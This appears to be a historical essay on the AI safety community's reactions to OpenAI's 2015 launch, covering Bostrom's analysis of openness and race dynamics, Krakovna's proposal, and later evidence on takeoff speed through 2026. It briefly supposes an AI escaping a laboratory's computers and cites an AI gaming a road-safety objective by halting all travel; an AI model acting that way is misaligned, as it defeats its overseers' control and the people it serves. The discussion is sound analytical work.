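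Schreiber hoped that OpenAI could publish a good set of tests for the safety of an AGI, in which case it might not matter who built one first. He called OpenAI "a massive boon" for this reason. Such tests would be easy to share, and they would reduce the advantage of skipping safety work, since a careless team would no longer have to invent its own. But the team would still have to run the tests and wait for the results, and the tests would have to catch faults that appear only in very capable systems.

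Sarah Constantin thought that OpenAI might set the wrong standard. Christiano was working on ways to make machine learning systems safe, which Constantin considered much easier than controlling an AI that can keep improving itself. Because OpenAI was the largest and most visible organization working on AI safety, Constantin feared that technical people would mistake this easier problem for the whole problem, especially as they could work on it without leaving an ordinary career in machine learning. Christiano answered that MIRI's researchers thought his approach impossible rather than too easy. He put its chance of working at "something like 50-50". If MIRI was right, other laboratories might copy OpenAI's methods and feel safe enough to go faster.

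Open Philanthropy tried to improve the chances of a good outcome by influencing OpenAI from inside. Its grant came with a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance jointly with another member. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, quoted the foundation as saying that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money. Wanting this influence was reasonable once OpenAI existed, whether or not founding it had been a good idea. A board member could argue for slowing OpenAI down, but had no say over DeepMind, Facebook or Baidu.

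Christiano's question about Musk's position also implies that if distrust of the leading laboratory justifies starting another, then anyone who comes to distrust the new one is justified in starting a third. In early 2023 Musk was approaching researchers about a laboratory to rival OpenAI, according to a news report that a commenter quoted on Astral Codex Ten.

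## The Future of Humanity Institute's analysis of which kinds of openness help

FHI does not seem to have commented publicly on OpenAI in December 2015. Its news that month was about its own work. The Oxford Martin School (2015), FHI's parent organization, quoted Bostrom on the new Leverhulme Centre in *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, and four days later *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) advertised four research posts. Fortune (2015) included Bostrom's warning about superintelligent genies and bottles in a column about the launch, but he had made that remark at a TED conference in March. We can infer little about what FHI thought from its silence, because Musk was paying for some of its research, which gave its staff a reason to be tactful.

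Bostrom finished *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) in April 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. FHI released the paper as a technical report, with a note that the views were the author's and not necessarily FHI's, and the journal *Global Policy* published it the next year. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) then promoted it as the first thorough study of openness in AI with existential risk in mind.

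Bostrom saw a good deal to like about openness, especially in the near term, although FHI had ties to DeepMind and secrecy would have suited DeepMind as the leading laboratory. His paper thanks all three of DeepMind's founders for comments, but none of OpenAI's. FHI and DeepMind researchers were meeting weekly to discuss safety, whereas FHI's review of 2016 mentions OpenAI only as a participant in a coming workshop.

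### Openness in the short term

Unless he said otherwise, Bostrom used "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already did a lot of this. No laboratory was completely open, since each could have installed webcams and microphones to let outsiders follow its meetings. The practical question was whether a bit more openness would help, and what kind.

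In the short term, openness spreads existing techniques. One person's use of a program doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so giving it away costs little. Bostrom expected the effect to be good but small, because so much was already public.

Over a longer period, openness could slow research down, because a company that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it. This is a serious objection to a law forcing every company to be open, but a weaker one to a single philanthropic laboratory giving away its own work, which is roughly what OpenAI was, since other companies can still profit from theirs. Bostrom cited an economic model in which even donated open research drives out so much commercial research that growth falls, but he thought a donor would probably speed progress more by funding open research, at least in basic science.

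He also noted that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a lab that wants the best young staff has a selfish reason to be open. Sutskever had privately given recruitment as OpenAI's reason for openness three months earlier.

Bostrom thought faster AI progress would be good in the near term. For example, road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and self-driving cars might eventually prevent most of those deaths. He worried about autonomous weapons and governments using AI to find dissidents, but expected the benefits to be larger. He concluded that almost any increase in openness is desirable from a near-term point of view.

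### How openness narrows the lead

For the long term, Bostrom considered the control problem and what he called the political problem, which is how to get whoever owns very powerful AI to use it for the common good. He thought openness would probably speed up AI development, though only modestly, leaving less time to solve either problem. He was more worried that it would make the race to develop AI closer.

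If all laboratories have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them will then be near the front, and the leader's margin will be smaller. If some of the safety work takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the AI is finished, a laboratory that is two years ahead can stop to do it and still be 18 months ahead. But if the laboratory is only three months ahead, a rival that skips the work can launch first. The more rivals there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will skip it.

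In the formal race model that Bostrom had helped develop, competitors choose to take more risk. The problem here is worse because a laboratory that refuses the risk loses its lead and perhaps any influence over what happens next.

In his slides *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom (2017) suggested that the leader's margin would be roughly a couple of years with little openness, a few months with a lot, and zero with complete openness. He put question marks after the first two estimates. The zero is hard to reconcile with his paper, because even if laboratories shared everything they knew, one with ten times as many computers might stay ahead.

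Safety might also make an AI less effective. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. He didn't say how large a lead would make up for this, but if the efficiency of AI doubled every six months, a laboratory would need to be more than three years ahead. A two-year lead would make its AI only 16 times as efficient as its nearest rival's, so slowing it down a hundredfold would put the laboratory behind.

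Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest if making AI safe takes a moderate amount of extra time. If it takes almost none, a narrow lead is enough, and if it takes longer than any lead a laboratory could realistically have, secrecy won't help. He hoped the leading laboratory could use its head start to develop better safety methods or to get everyone to agree not to launch the more dangerous AIs, though two years is a short time to negotiate a worldwide agreement.

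### What a closer race might do for everyone else

Bostrom accepted the founders' main point, that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer will keep all the benefits of advanced AI. But he found a way openness could help a small group take control.

Suppose building the AI takes k ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A lone researcher who works for y years finds a particular idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all k ideas with probability p^k. For a team of n people, r becomes r × n. If ry is 0.1, the lone researcher has about a 10 percent chance of finding each idea, and a team of ten has about a 63 percent chance. When three ideas are missing, the team is about 290 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all of them. If open research has already supplied two, the team is less than seven times as likely to find the last one.

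Openness therefore improves the odds of what Bostrom called a "guy in a garage". If ordinary computers are already powerful enough to run the finished AI, that person might gain the kind of power that Musk wanted nobody to have. If computing power is scarce, shared algorithms give more influence to governments and rich companies, which can afford the machines. Bostrom didn't know whether algorithms or computing power would be the bottleneck, so he couldn't say whether openness would strengthen the already powerful.

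Bostrom thought openness would also make a "singleton" less likely, his term for a world in which a single decision-making body, whether a dictatorship or a democratic world government, can settle the largest disputes. OpenAI's founders saw a lower chance of one dominant power as an advantage, but Bostrom thought it might be catastrophic. If biotechnology ever makes it cheap to create a devastating microbe and very expensive to defend against one, then in a world with many independent powers, somebody will eventually release it. A divided world might also be unable to protect AIs if they turn out to have welfare. Their owners would keep copying them until an additional copy earned only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware, and if one country banned this, the work could move to another.

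These are good reasons to want countries to cooperate, but weaker reasons to want whatever kind of singleton happens to emerge. Bostrom wrote much more in the paper about the dangers of a divided world than about those of a bad world government.

Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. He pointed out that competition among modern humans had done little to protect the other human species. But he gave a better version of the founders' argument than they had. Different developers would give their AIs different goals, whereas a single developer would want all of its AIs to serve its own goals. If no AI or alliance of AIs were strong enough to seize control, they might compete for human customers by offering good deals, as companies do. Bostrom thought this would probably require a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs. Without one, people might be more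 like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, hoping they had picked the winning ally.

Bostrom found outside scrutiny the most convincing benefit of openness. Outsiders who can study an AI can make it more powerful as well as safer, so scrutiny helps only if safety gains more from it. He had a plausible reason to think it would. A laboratory that overestimates its AI's abilities will soon find out when the AI fails, but one that overestimates its AI's safety may not find out until there is an accident. Outsiders may also care more about safety than employees do, since they have less to gain from the product.

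Bostrom wrote that outsiders might do more harm than good at an unusually conscientious laboratory by diluting its concern for safety. He added in a footnote that most groups will probably think they are unusually conscientious whether they are or not, so this is an easy excuse for secrecy. OpenAI could have used this excuse, because its founders thought they would be more careful than Google.

### His judgment on each kind of openness

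The table gives Bostrom's judgments on each kind of openness. He discussed source code and science mostly together.

| What a laboratory shares | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Good. More people can use existing tools cheaply. | Risky near the end of a race, because rivals can catch up. It may spread the benefits of AI more widely. |
| Science, including algorithms | Good. It probably speeds up research, especially basic research. | Risky for the same reason. Sharing early may do little harm if the ideas would have spread anyway. |
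| Data | Mostly good, though users' privacy may need protecting. | Similar to source code, but many data sets are useful for only one product. |
| Safety techniques | Good. | Good, if the laboratory can share them without revealing too much else. |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Good. People can see what is coming. | Mixed. Society can prepare and governments can step in, but rivals may race harder. |
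| Goals and plans | Good. | Good. Projects with widely shared goals gain support, and rivals have less reason to fear them. |

Judging by the long-term column, it is better for a laboratory to be open about its goals and how it keeps its AI safe, but more careful about sharing how the AI works. OpenAI's promise in December 2015 mostly covered papers, code and patents, which are in the riskier rows.

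### Present and future people

Bostrom thought the verdict on openness might depend on whose welfare counts. Some people give much more weight to those already alive, while others count future generations equally and care most that humanity survives.

Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. If a superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, getting it a year earlier would save almost 1 percent of the people now alive. Someone who cared only about people alive today could accept nearly a percentage point of additional extinction risk in exchange. But if a thousand times as many people will live in the future, provided humanity survives, an additional percentage point of risk means an expected loss of ten times the present population, while getting superintelligence a year earlier still saves less than 1 percent of the present population.

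Bostrom gave another reason why people alive today might prefer a close race. A future civilization could have so many resources that even a tiny share would give a person almost everything money can buy. Getting some share would matter far more to that person than how large it was, and a close race makes it more likely that many people get a share.

The two views are closer on pausing than on speed. By the same rough calculation, about half a percent of people alive today would die during a six-month pause. Even someone who ignores future people should want the pause if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Openness that makes pausing impossible could therefore be bad for both present and future people. Wider sharing of AI's benefits wouldn't help people alive today if the AI killed them.

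### What Bostrom said about OpenAI

Bostrom named OpenAI only twice in the paper. In the introduction he wrote that it had openness "explicitly built into its brand identity", and later he quoted Musk to illustrate the hope that openness would prevent a monopoly. He didn't say whether the founders should have started OpenAI or whether it should publish less, and he called his conclusions "tentative and preliminary".

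Bostrom came closest to a judgment when he considered a laboratory that starts open and closes later. If advanced AI is far off, anything the laboratory publishes today will probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so early openness brings the near-term benefits and does little long-term harm. Sutskever had proposed much the same policy to OpenAI's other founders in January. But Bostrom saw that this policy undermines one of the main arguments for openness, because if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today is no assurance that it will share advanced AI. He also noted that opening up later may be easier than closing later, which would count against starting open.

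Bostrom was more critical in the press. In *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times article, Thornhill (2016) reported that Bostrom saw OpenAI's nonprofit form and its aim of benefiting everyone as its main strength, but wasn't convinced that the free flow of information was obviously a virtue. According to Thornhill, Bostrom worried that AI research "may be too open, rather than too closed". His examples were software for autonomous weapons and surveillance tools that could protect a dictator from rebellion. In the paper he had treated such cases as possible exceptions to a general policy of openness, because most basic research isn't tied to any one use.

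In his slides the January after the interview, Bostrom recommended "openness for now", so the interview should not be read as a call for OpenAI to abandon openness in 2016. He wanted the leading groups to prepare to coordinate or pool their research, to become able to withhold science and algorithms until sharing them was safe, and to "credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence". Such a commitment partly answers his own objection to temporary openness, since a laboratory can promise to share what AI produces without promising to share the AI. It is hard to make others believe that promise. The paper suggests that developers could own stock in one another, so that each would profit if a rival won.

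Hoffman later cited Bostrom's paper and Alexander's essay when warning against openly sharing very destructive technology. The paper supports that warning for the final stage of a race. But Hoffman was criticizing OpenAI for sharing its results in 2017, and Bostrom's argument implied that sharing then would do little harm if advanced AI was still far off.

### Krakovna's compromise

In "Clopen AI", an opinion piece for FLI, Krakovna tried to turn this kind of analysis into rules that companies could follow. She divided information about AI into strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards, and technical information, such as papers, data and code. She credited Bostrom with the view that strategic openness is likely to be good in both the short and the long term. He did hold that view about goals, but he was less sure about forecasts, because sharing them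 might intensify a race.

Krakovna distinguished publishing papers from releasing code more sharply than Bostrom had, because a neural network's results also depend on settings that are hard to get right and on the computers the original team used. But she thought it would be impractical for companies to release no code, because their researchers want recognition and want others to be able to check their results.

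Her most original suggestion was to publish an AI's objective function and withhold its optimizer. In a program that learns to play a video game, the objective function might count the points. The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the program so that it scores more.

Publishing only the objective has advantages. The public could discover that an AI for running hospitals was scored only on cost. Readers might also find loopholes. For example, an AI with the objective of reducing road deaths could satisfy it best by stopping all travel. Careless laboratories could copy a good objective designed by a careful one. Somebody with bad intentions would still lack the optimizer.

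But for many AIs, the objective would be hard to read from the code. Bostrom's slides list several approaches to control that researchers were studying, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's goals from their behavior, and agents that try to maximize approval. From the published code for an approval-maximizing agent, the public might learn only that it seeks approval. They would also need the data to learn whose approval it seeks and what those people approve of. Krakovna considered data relatively safe to share, so she could extend her proposal to cover it, but the public would then have to judge a huge collection of examples instead of a short statement of values.

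Readers might also miss loopholes that a powerful optimizer would find, and they couldn't run the optimizer to check, because the company would have withheld it. They could try the objective with a weaker optimizer, but Alexander had already argued that tests on weak AIs can miss the worst faults of strong ones. His contraception example also suggests that the AI may not end up pursuing even a perfect objective. Krakovna's proposal is therefore more useful for the political problem than for the control problem, because people could see whose values a company had chosen but not whether the AI would act on them.

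It also depends on the company publishing the objective it really uses. Krakovna acknowledged that it is hard to check how much technical information a company is sharing, or to enforce either complete openness or complete secrecy, but she saw little downside in the leading AI companies agreeing on joint guidelines about what to share in the short and long term. Bostrom had suggested in a footnote that a trusted neutral party could monitor progress at different organizations and help settle disagreements. If that party could also inspect the code, it could compare the published objective with the real one. Without such an inspector, the companies most likely to follow the guidelines are those already inclined to be careful.

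## What was hedged, left unsaid or later corrected

Krakovna co-founded FLI, but FLI did not adopt her compromise on openness as its own view. It added a note under her article that its op-eds "do not necessarily represent FLI's opinions or views", and FHI had attached a similar disclaimer to Bostrom's paper. Such disclaimers are routine, but they make it hard to tell what either institute thought of OpenAI. Krakovna also wrote that people in the AI safety community disagreed about openness. Some people who did take a position in December 2015 later changed what they had written.

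### What FLI published

On the day of the launch, Conn posted OpenAI's press release on FLI's website without comment. FLI reprinted Alexander's essay on 17 December, crediting it to "a guest blogger", and Fan's interview with Karpathy on 21 December. FLI did not indicate in these posts whether it found the founders' case or Alexander's more convincing.

FLI came closest to a verdict in a staff article that described OpenAI's launch as a gain for safety. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) listed the launch among the events that had made 2015 "a big year for AI safety research", along with the Puerto Rico conference, Musk's donation and the Leverhulme Centre. Conn wrote that OpenAI would let some of the top minds in the field "address safety-related problems as they come up". On the same day, FLI also published Alexander's essay, which argued that the launch might lead to human extinction.

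Conn's article was mostly about a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society, held during the NIPS conference in Montreal. One speaker, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, argued that researchers should work on safety before they urgently needed the answers. By that standard, it is not enough to deal with safety problems as they come up.

The symposium also produced an objection to Alexander's fear that AI might go from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in a month. Conn reported that the panelists all expected AI to improve incrementally, however intelligent it eventually became. The panelists also broadly agreed that AI threatened jobs and that safety research was worth doing, but they differed over when it should start. Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of traveling to Alpha Centauri,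 while Legg wanted safety research to start immediately. Because they disagreed so much about timing, their agreement on gradual progress is some evidence for it, although none of them had seen a human-level AI develop.

Four days later, FLI's readers could see that Conn had been too generous to OpenAI. Karpathy told Fan that a nonprofit with "sharing and safety in its DNA" was the best option for the field, but he also said that OpenAI was not actively working on safety. These remarks are compatible if the founders intended to work on safety later.

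Karpathy also accepted part of Alexander's argument. He found the idea of a chimpanzee-level AI just as scary as a human-level one, because evolution got from chimps to people very quickly by its own standards and researchers might overshoot in the same way. He was reassured by the history of AI research, which had moved fast but without sudden breakthroughs. So at least one of OpenAI's founding staff had considered a fast takeoff and still favored sharing by default.

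Conn's review of FLI's year, dated 31 December, does not mention OpenAI, but this is poor evidence of what FLI thought of it. The review is mainly a list of FLI's own conferences, letters, talks and press coverage, and it also leaves out the Leverhulme Centre. Still, the new billion-dollar laboratory would have been an obvious example for the review's opening, which cites a Washington Post article arguing that the movement for beneficial AI had gone mainstream in 2015.

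Musk's $10 million had paid for most of FLI's grants program, so the institute had a reason to be tactful about his new laboratory. Nothing shows that this affected what FLI published, and it reprinted the best-known attack on OpenAI the day the attack appeared.

### What effective altruists wrote

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum seem to have written little about OpenAI in its first year, and may not have started a thread on the launch. This doesn't show that effective altruists were indifferent, since many of them probably also read LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, where people were already arguing about OpenAI.

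The most useful discussion on the forum came ten months later, when MIRI (2016) answered questions there on 12 October. Someone asked what MIRI thought of OpenAI, whether the two were competing for talent and for "control of the AI safety narrative", and whether one of them was likely to disappear.

Rob Bensinger answered for MIRI that OpenAI, like DeepMind, mainly did capabilities research but was "unusually interested in long-term safety issues". He said MIRI regarded OpenAI's staff as collaborators and was very happy with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which some of them had helped write. MIRI had also helped lead a safety discussion at an OpenAI event and contributed to Gym, OpenAI's collection of test environments for AI programs.

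Bensinger then explained that OpenAI had affected MIRI's plans in some welcome ways. OpenAI was better placed to persuade skeptics that the long-run risk was serious, so MIRI could spend less time trying. OpenAI might also mediate between the leading laboratories, since it was a nonprofit and said it wanted to work with other organizations.

Other effects were worrying. Another leading laboratory created more opportunities for conflicts and arms races, which Bensinger called "a serious risk". In response, MIRI was putting more of its outreach into getting the big laboratories to collaborate. More money for cutting-edge research also meant that AGI would arrive sooner, so MIRI was giving slightly more attention to work that would be useful in that case.

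This was the argument about race dynamics in a friendly tone, six months before Hoffman published a hostile version. Bensinger was also more confident than the LessWrong commenter who had doubted that a billion dollars alone would speed AI up much. But Bensinger did not say whether OpenAI's good effects outweighed its bad ones.

In the same session, Malo Bourgon listed people outside MIRI whose alignment work was worth following. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, were at OpenAI. Karpathy had said the previous December that nobody there was actively working on safety, so this was a clear change, and one that Soares had publicly hoped for.

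Bourgon also said that ideally the world would coordinate on building AGI, perhaps through a single joint project. A second well-funded laboratory makes such coordination harder unless it is willing to merge with the first. Asked what MIRI would do if it learned how to build a safe AI, Bourgon said it might need to be careful with the results because they could also help somebody build an unsafe one, and linked to Bostrom's paper on openness. MIRI was reserving the option to withhold dangerous work, an option Alexander had wanted OpenAI to use.

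Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the first detailed judgment of OpenAI by a major funder in the movement when it explained its $30 million grant that March. It disclosed that it had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks of AI at the launch and with the remedy OpenAI proposed. Open Philanthropy thought distributing AI broadly might reduce the danger or increase it. It could increase the danger, for example, if an institution needed to keep a major breakthrough secure to prevent misuse or accidents. The grant page cites only three documents, including Alexander's essay.

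In a mission statement written after its launch post, OpenAI spoke of distributing AGI's benefits rather than AI itself. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was no longer aware of any clear disagreements, though it would not be surprised by new ones. It was therefore backing OpenAI as it was in 2017, so its grant can't count as approval of the plan the founders announced in 2015.

Open Philanthropy was also unusually frank on the page about its conflicts of interest. Amodei and Christiano both advised Open Philanthropy, and they lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication. The disclosures are to Open Philanthropy's credit, but because of these ties its favorable opinion was not an outsider's.

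### Soares's correction

In November 2021, Soares struck through the sentence in which he had welcomed OpenAI on MIRI's behalf. It is still legible on MIRI's website, above a note in which he explains that it was potentially misleading in two respects about what he thought at the time.

The first was his mood. As far as he could remember, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" about OpenAI, but he had put only the optimism into the sentence.

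The second was an unintended ambiguity. He had been optimistic that OpenAI would produce promising alignment research "in addition to AI capabilities research". He meant that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organization and that he hoped it would also do a good amount of alignment research, but a reader could think he was hoping for a lot of both. The difference mattered to MIRI because faster capabilities research leaves less time to solve alignment.

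Soares was recalling a feeling from almost six years earlier, and said so. By 2021 there was also more reason to remember having had doubts, since his colleague Yudkowsky wrote that year that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Soares may have remembered more doubt than he felt at the time, as people often do when they come to regret an opinion.

The second half of Soares's correction has good support. Bensinger had described OpenAI in nearly the same terms in 2016, when MIRI had no obvious reason to rewrite its history. The original wording also fits, since Soares called the alignment research "promising" and mentioned the capabilities research as if it were going to happen anyway. Soares's pessimism is harder to check. MIRI's next newsletter was cooler about OpenAI than his post, but it was too short to show much.

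Soares didn't say what he had been pessimistic about. It could have been open release, a race, or the arrival of more money for AI research, and each would imply a different criticism of OpenAI. He also didn't explain why he had kept his pessimism to himself, though he was hoping to collaborate with OpenAI's founders. At least one LessWrong reader with doubts about OpenAI had been reassured to hear that MIRI was in touch with the founders, and might have been less reassured to learn that Soares still had a lot of pessimism after talking to them.

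### The two versions of Alexander's essay

Alexander also revised his Slate Star Codex essay without marking the changes. FLI's copy has the original text. In the version now on the blog, the argument and conclusion are the same, but many of the sentences are different.

Near the end, Alexander originally wrote that he was "terrified that it's come to this", but in the present version he is "scared". A more important change follows his explanation that openness would help if AI progressed slowly and were easy to control. He originally continued, "Unfortunately, I think we live in a different world", and described one where AI becomes superhuman very quickly and is very difficult to control without preparation. In the present version he only asks what happens if progress isn't slow and control isn't easy.

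He made several smaller retreats:

- He cut a claim that most people thinking about AI risk saw a very good chance that powerful AIs would be impossible to use.
- He originally wrote that an AI with a perverse goal would not correct itself unless its makers gave it some way to do so, which would be hard. Now it would not "necessarily" correct itself.
- He had expected computers in general to resist changes to their goals even more than people do. He now says this only of computers "with more goal-directed architecture".
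- He had quoted Musk as saying that AIs are "more dangerous than nukes". The quotation now begins with "potentially".

These changes make the essay more careful without weakening its argument much. Suppose that openness does 20 units of harm if AI is fast and hard to control, and 1 unit of good if it isn't. If p is the probability of the dangerous case, openness does more expected harm than good when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 5 percent). With these numbers, Alexander could argue against openness even if he thought the dangerous case was unlikely.

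However, the figure of 20 is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction, and that openness would do a lot to prevent one, would choose a much lower figure. At 1 unit of harm for 1 unit of good, the dangerous case would have to be more likely than not for the conclusion to hold. In the original essay, Alexander could partly avoid this dispute by saying which world he thought we were in. The revised essay relies more on his claim that the harms openness would prevent are comparatively minor.

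Some of the revisions made the essay sharper. Alexander had written that a hard takeoff would make OpenAI's strategy look "a lot more problematic", and he now says it "stops being useful". In a sarcastic passage about inequality, he first asked readers to imagine a dystopia in which rich people "had more power than the rest of us", but now they merely have "nicer things". The new joke is easier to agree with, but it replaces the founders' worry about power with one about luxuries, which nobody at OpenAI had raised.

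Other changes seem to be matters of taste. In his example of a hard takeoff, the AI originally solved P = NP, a question about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. The AI now proves the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

It isn't clear when Alexander made the revisions. The first comment under the Slate Star Codex essay quotes a line about H. G. Wells's "thesis" that now describes what Wells "believed", so Alexander changed at least that line after readers had started to reply. A blogger's excerpt from the essay, posted on 26 December, still includes the statement that we live in a different world. Unless the blogger copied the text several days earlier, Alexander changed that sentence after Christmas.

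It is therefore unclear which version OpenAI's founders saw when Hassabis sent Musk the link on 2 January. Sutskever's summary described what would follow if a hard takeoff happened. That matches the revised text slightly better, but he could easily have summarized the original that way.

Alexander kept the passage in which he hoped that the founders were smarter than he was and knew something he didn't. In a more specific comment on Slate Star Codex, he called it "very weird" that Musk was helping to launch OpenAI while understanding the danger so well, and he had no good explanation for it. He hoped that he was wrong or had failed to understand how vigilant Musk planned to be, but the interview with Levy had not increased his confidence.

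Alexander feared that OpenAI would publish everything, but the founders knew some things he didn't. Altman had already proposed to Musk that OpenAI should need its board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity, and within about two weeks of Alexander's essay, Sutskever and Musk had agreed that OpenAI would eventually share less. Neither fact shows that the founders knew any more than he did about how to control a superhuman AI.

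### Opinions that came out later

A later recollection suggests that there was more private opposition to OpenAI than people expressed in public. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, someone who had been in "the AI risk scene" around the time of the founding recalled that people there considered it a reasonable thing to do, "although I think the most careful thinkers were against it". This person didn't name those thinkers, and may be remembering them as careful because they now agree with them.

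The other recollection is second-hand. In a discussion of *What just happened*, a LessWrong retrospective on AI alignment, a commenter reported that Yudkowsky had said in an interview, "I did my crying in 2015". The commenter presumed that Yudkowsky meant after OpenAI's founding. That would fit what Yudkowsky wrote in 2021, but it is still a guess.

Hibbard became more confident that openness was safe. In his reply to Alexander, he had admitted that open source might help Dr. Amoral. Later, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, he wrote that giving algorithms to "bad guys" was "not such a big advantage", because their AIs would really need data about the world, and collecting it would expose them. He expected many people to object that they would lose a competitive advantage by being transparent, but thought the stakes for humanity outweighed that.

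The table compares how people judged OpenAI, or the openness it promised, with what they said later or in private. The first two columns cover statements up to March 2017.

| | Public verdict | Reservations stated then | Later or private view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, for MIRI | "Excited" and "optimistic" | None | Said in 2021 that he had also felt "a bunch of pessimism" |
| Conn, for FLI | One of the year's gains for AI safety | None | None known |
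| Alexander, on Slate Star Codex | Open release is too dangerous | Hoped the founders knew something he didn't | Softened some of his wording; by 2026 was neutral on whether companies should release trained systems |
| Brundage | Undecided | Companies in a race may skip precautions | Went to work at OpenAI |
| Goertzel | "A Very Good Thing" | Admitted bias in favor of his own open-source project | None known |
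| Hibbard | AI should be transparent | Open source might help Dr. Amoral | Thought the help would be small |
| Hassabis | None known | None known | Warned Musk privately that open-sourcing AI might be "actually very dangerous" |
| Bostrom | Openness is mostly good for now, but risky near the end of a race | Called his conclusions tentative | None known |
| Krakovna | Share some kinds of information and withhold others | Companies' openness is hard to verify or enforce | None known |
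| Bensinger, for MIRI | A capabilities laboratory with an unusual interest in safety | Arms races and less time before AGI | None known |
| Open Philanthropy | Worth $30 million, mainly for the partnership | Expected that disagreements might arise | Disclosed in 2017 that it had disagreed with the launch message |

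## Where the positions parted, and what has happened since

The people who judged OpenAI in 2015 and 2016 disagreed mostly about how AI would develop, which nobody could check at the time. Some of those disagreements can now be checked. The evidence is strongest on how fast AI improves and how well developers control it, and weakest on whether OpenAI caused a race.

### How fast AI would improve

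Alexander thought a hard takeoff likely enough to plan for, while Karpathy, Hibbard and the panelists in Montreal expected steadier progress. In Alexander's revised example, the AI goes from the level of a cow to proving the Riemann hypothesis and starting to build a ring around the sun in a month.

On 20 November 2026, almost eleven years after the launch, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He works for Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, and made the proof with its AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted,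 and ran the proof through several independent checkers.

The ring around the sun has not been built, and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took longer than a month. The hypothesis states that certain zeros of a function called zeta all lie on one line. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove it and failed, but had improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of those zeros that lie on the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that week that the problem was no closer to a solution. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered a weaker result, which only keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. The full proof followed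 a month later. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) relays Quanta's account that it took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance.

This was not a hard takeoff in Alexander's sense, because Claude was already far more capable than a cow in August and people had spent years using and testing weaker systems. Karpathy and the panelists were right about that. Ng's comparison of human-level AI to Alpha Centauri now looks wrong.

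But the proof came only 102 days after Anthropic's report of failure. Even if AI as a whole improves smoothly, it can go from failing at a particular task to succeeding within a few months, and informed observers may not expect it. That is harmless when the task is proving a theorem, but if the task were escaping from a laboratory's computers, the laboratory might have had about three months' warning.

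The better evidence for a fast takeoff concerns AI research itself. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to Lorica's summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Hibbard had expected the need for computing power to keep AI from improving suddenly. A doubled pace isn't sudden, but it seems to come mainly from AI helping with research, a factor he gave little weight.

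The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the most important parts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

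In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) A model's ability depends on the amount of computing power used and how efficiently the software uses it. Suppose each accounted for half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If those computers matter as much as the researchers' own work, that work has to go 3², or nine, times as fast.

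Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten by now because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. However, the answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. If the true figure is 1.4, the same calculation gives a little over three.

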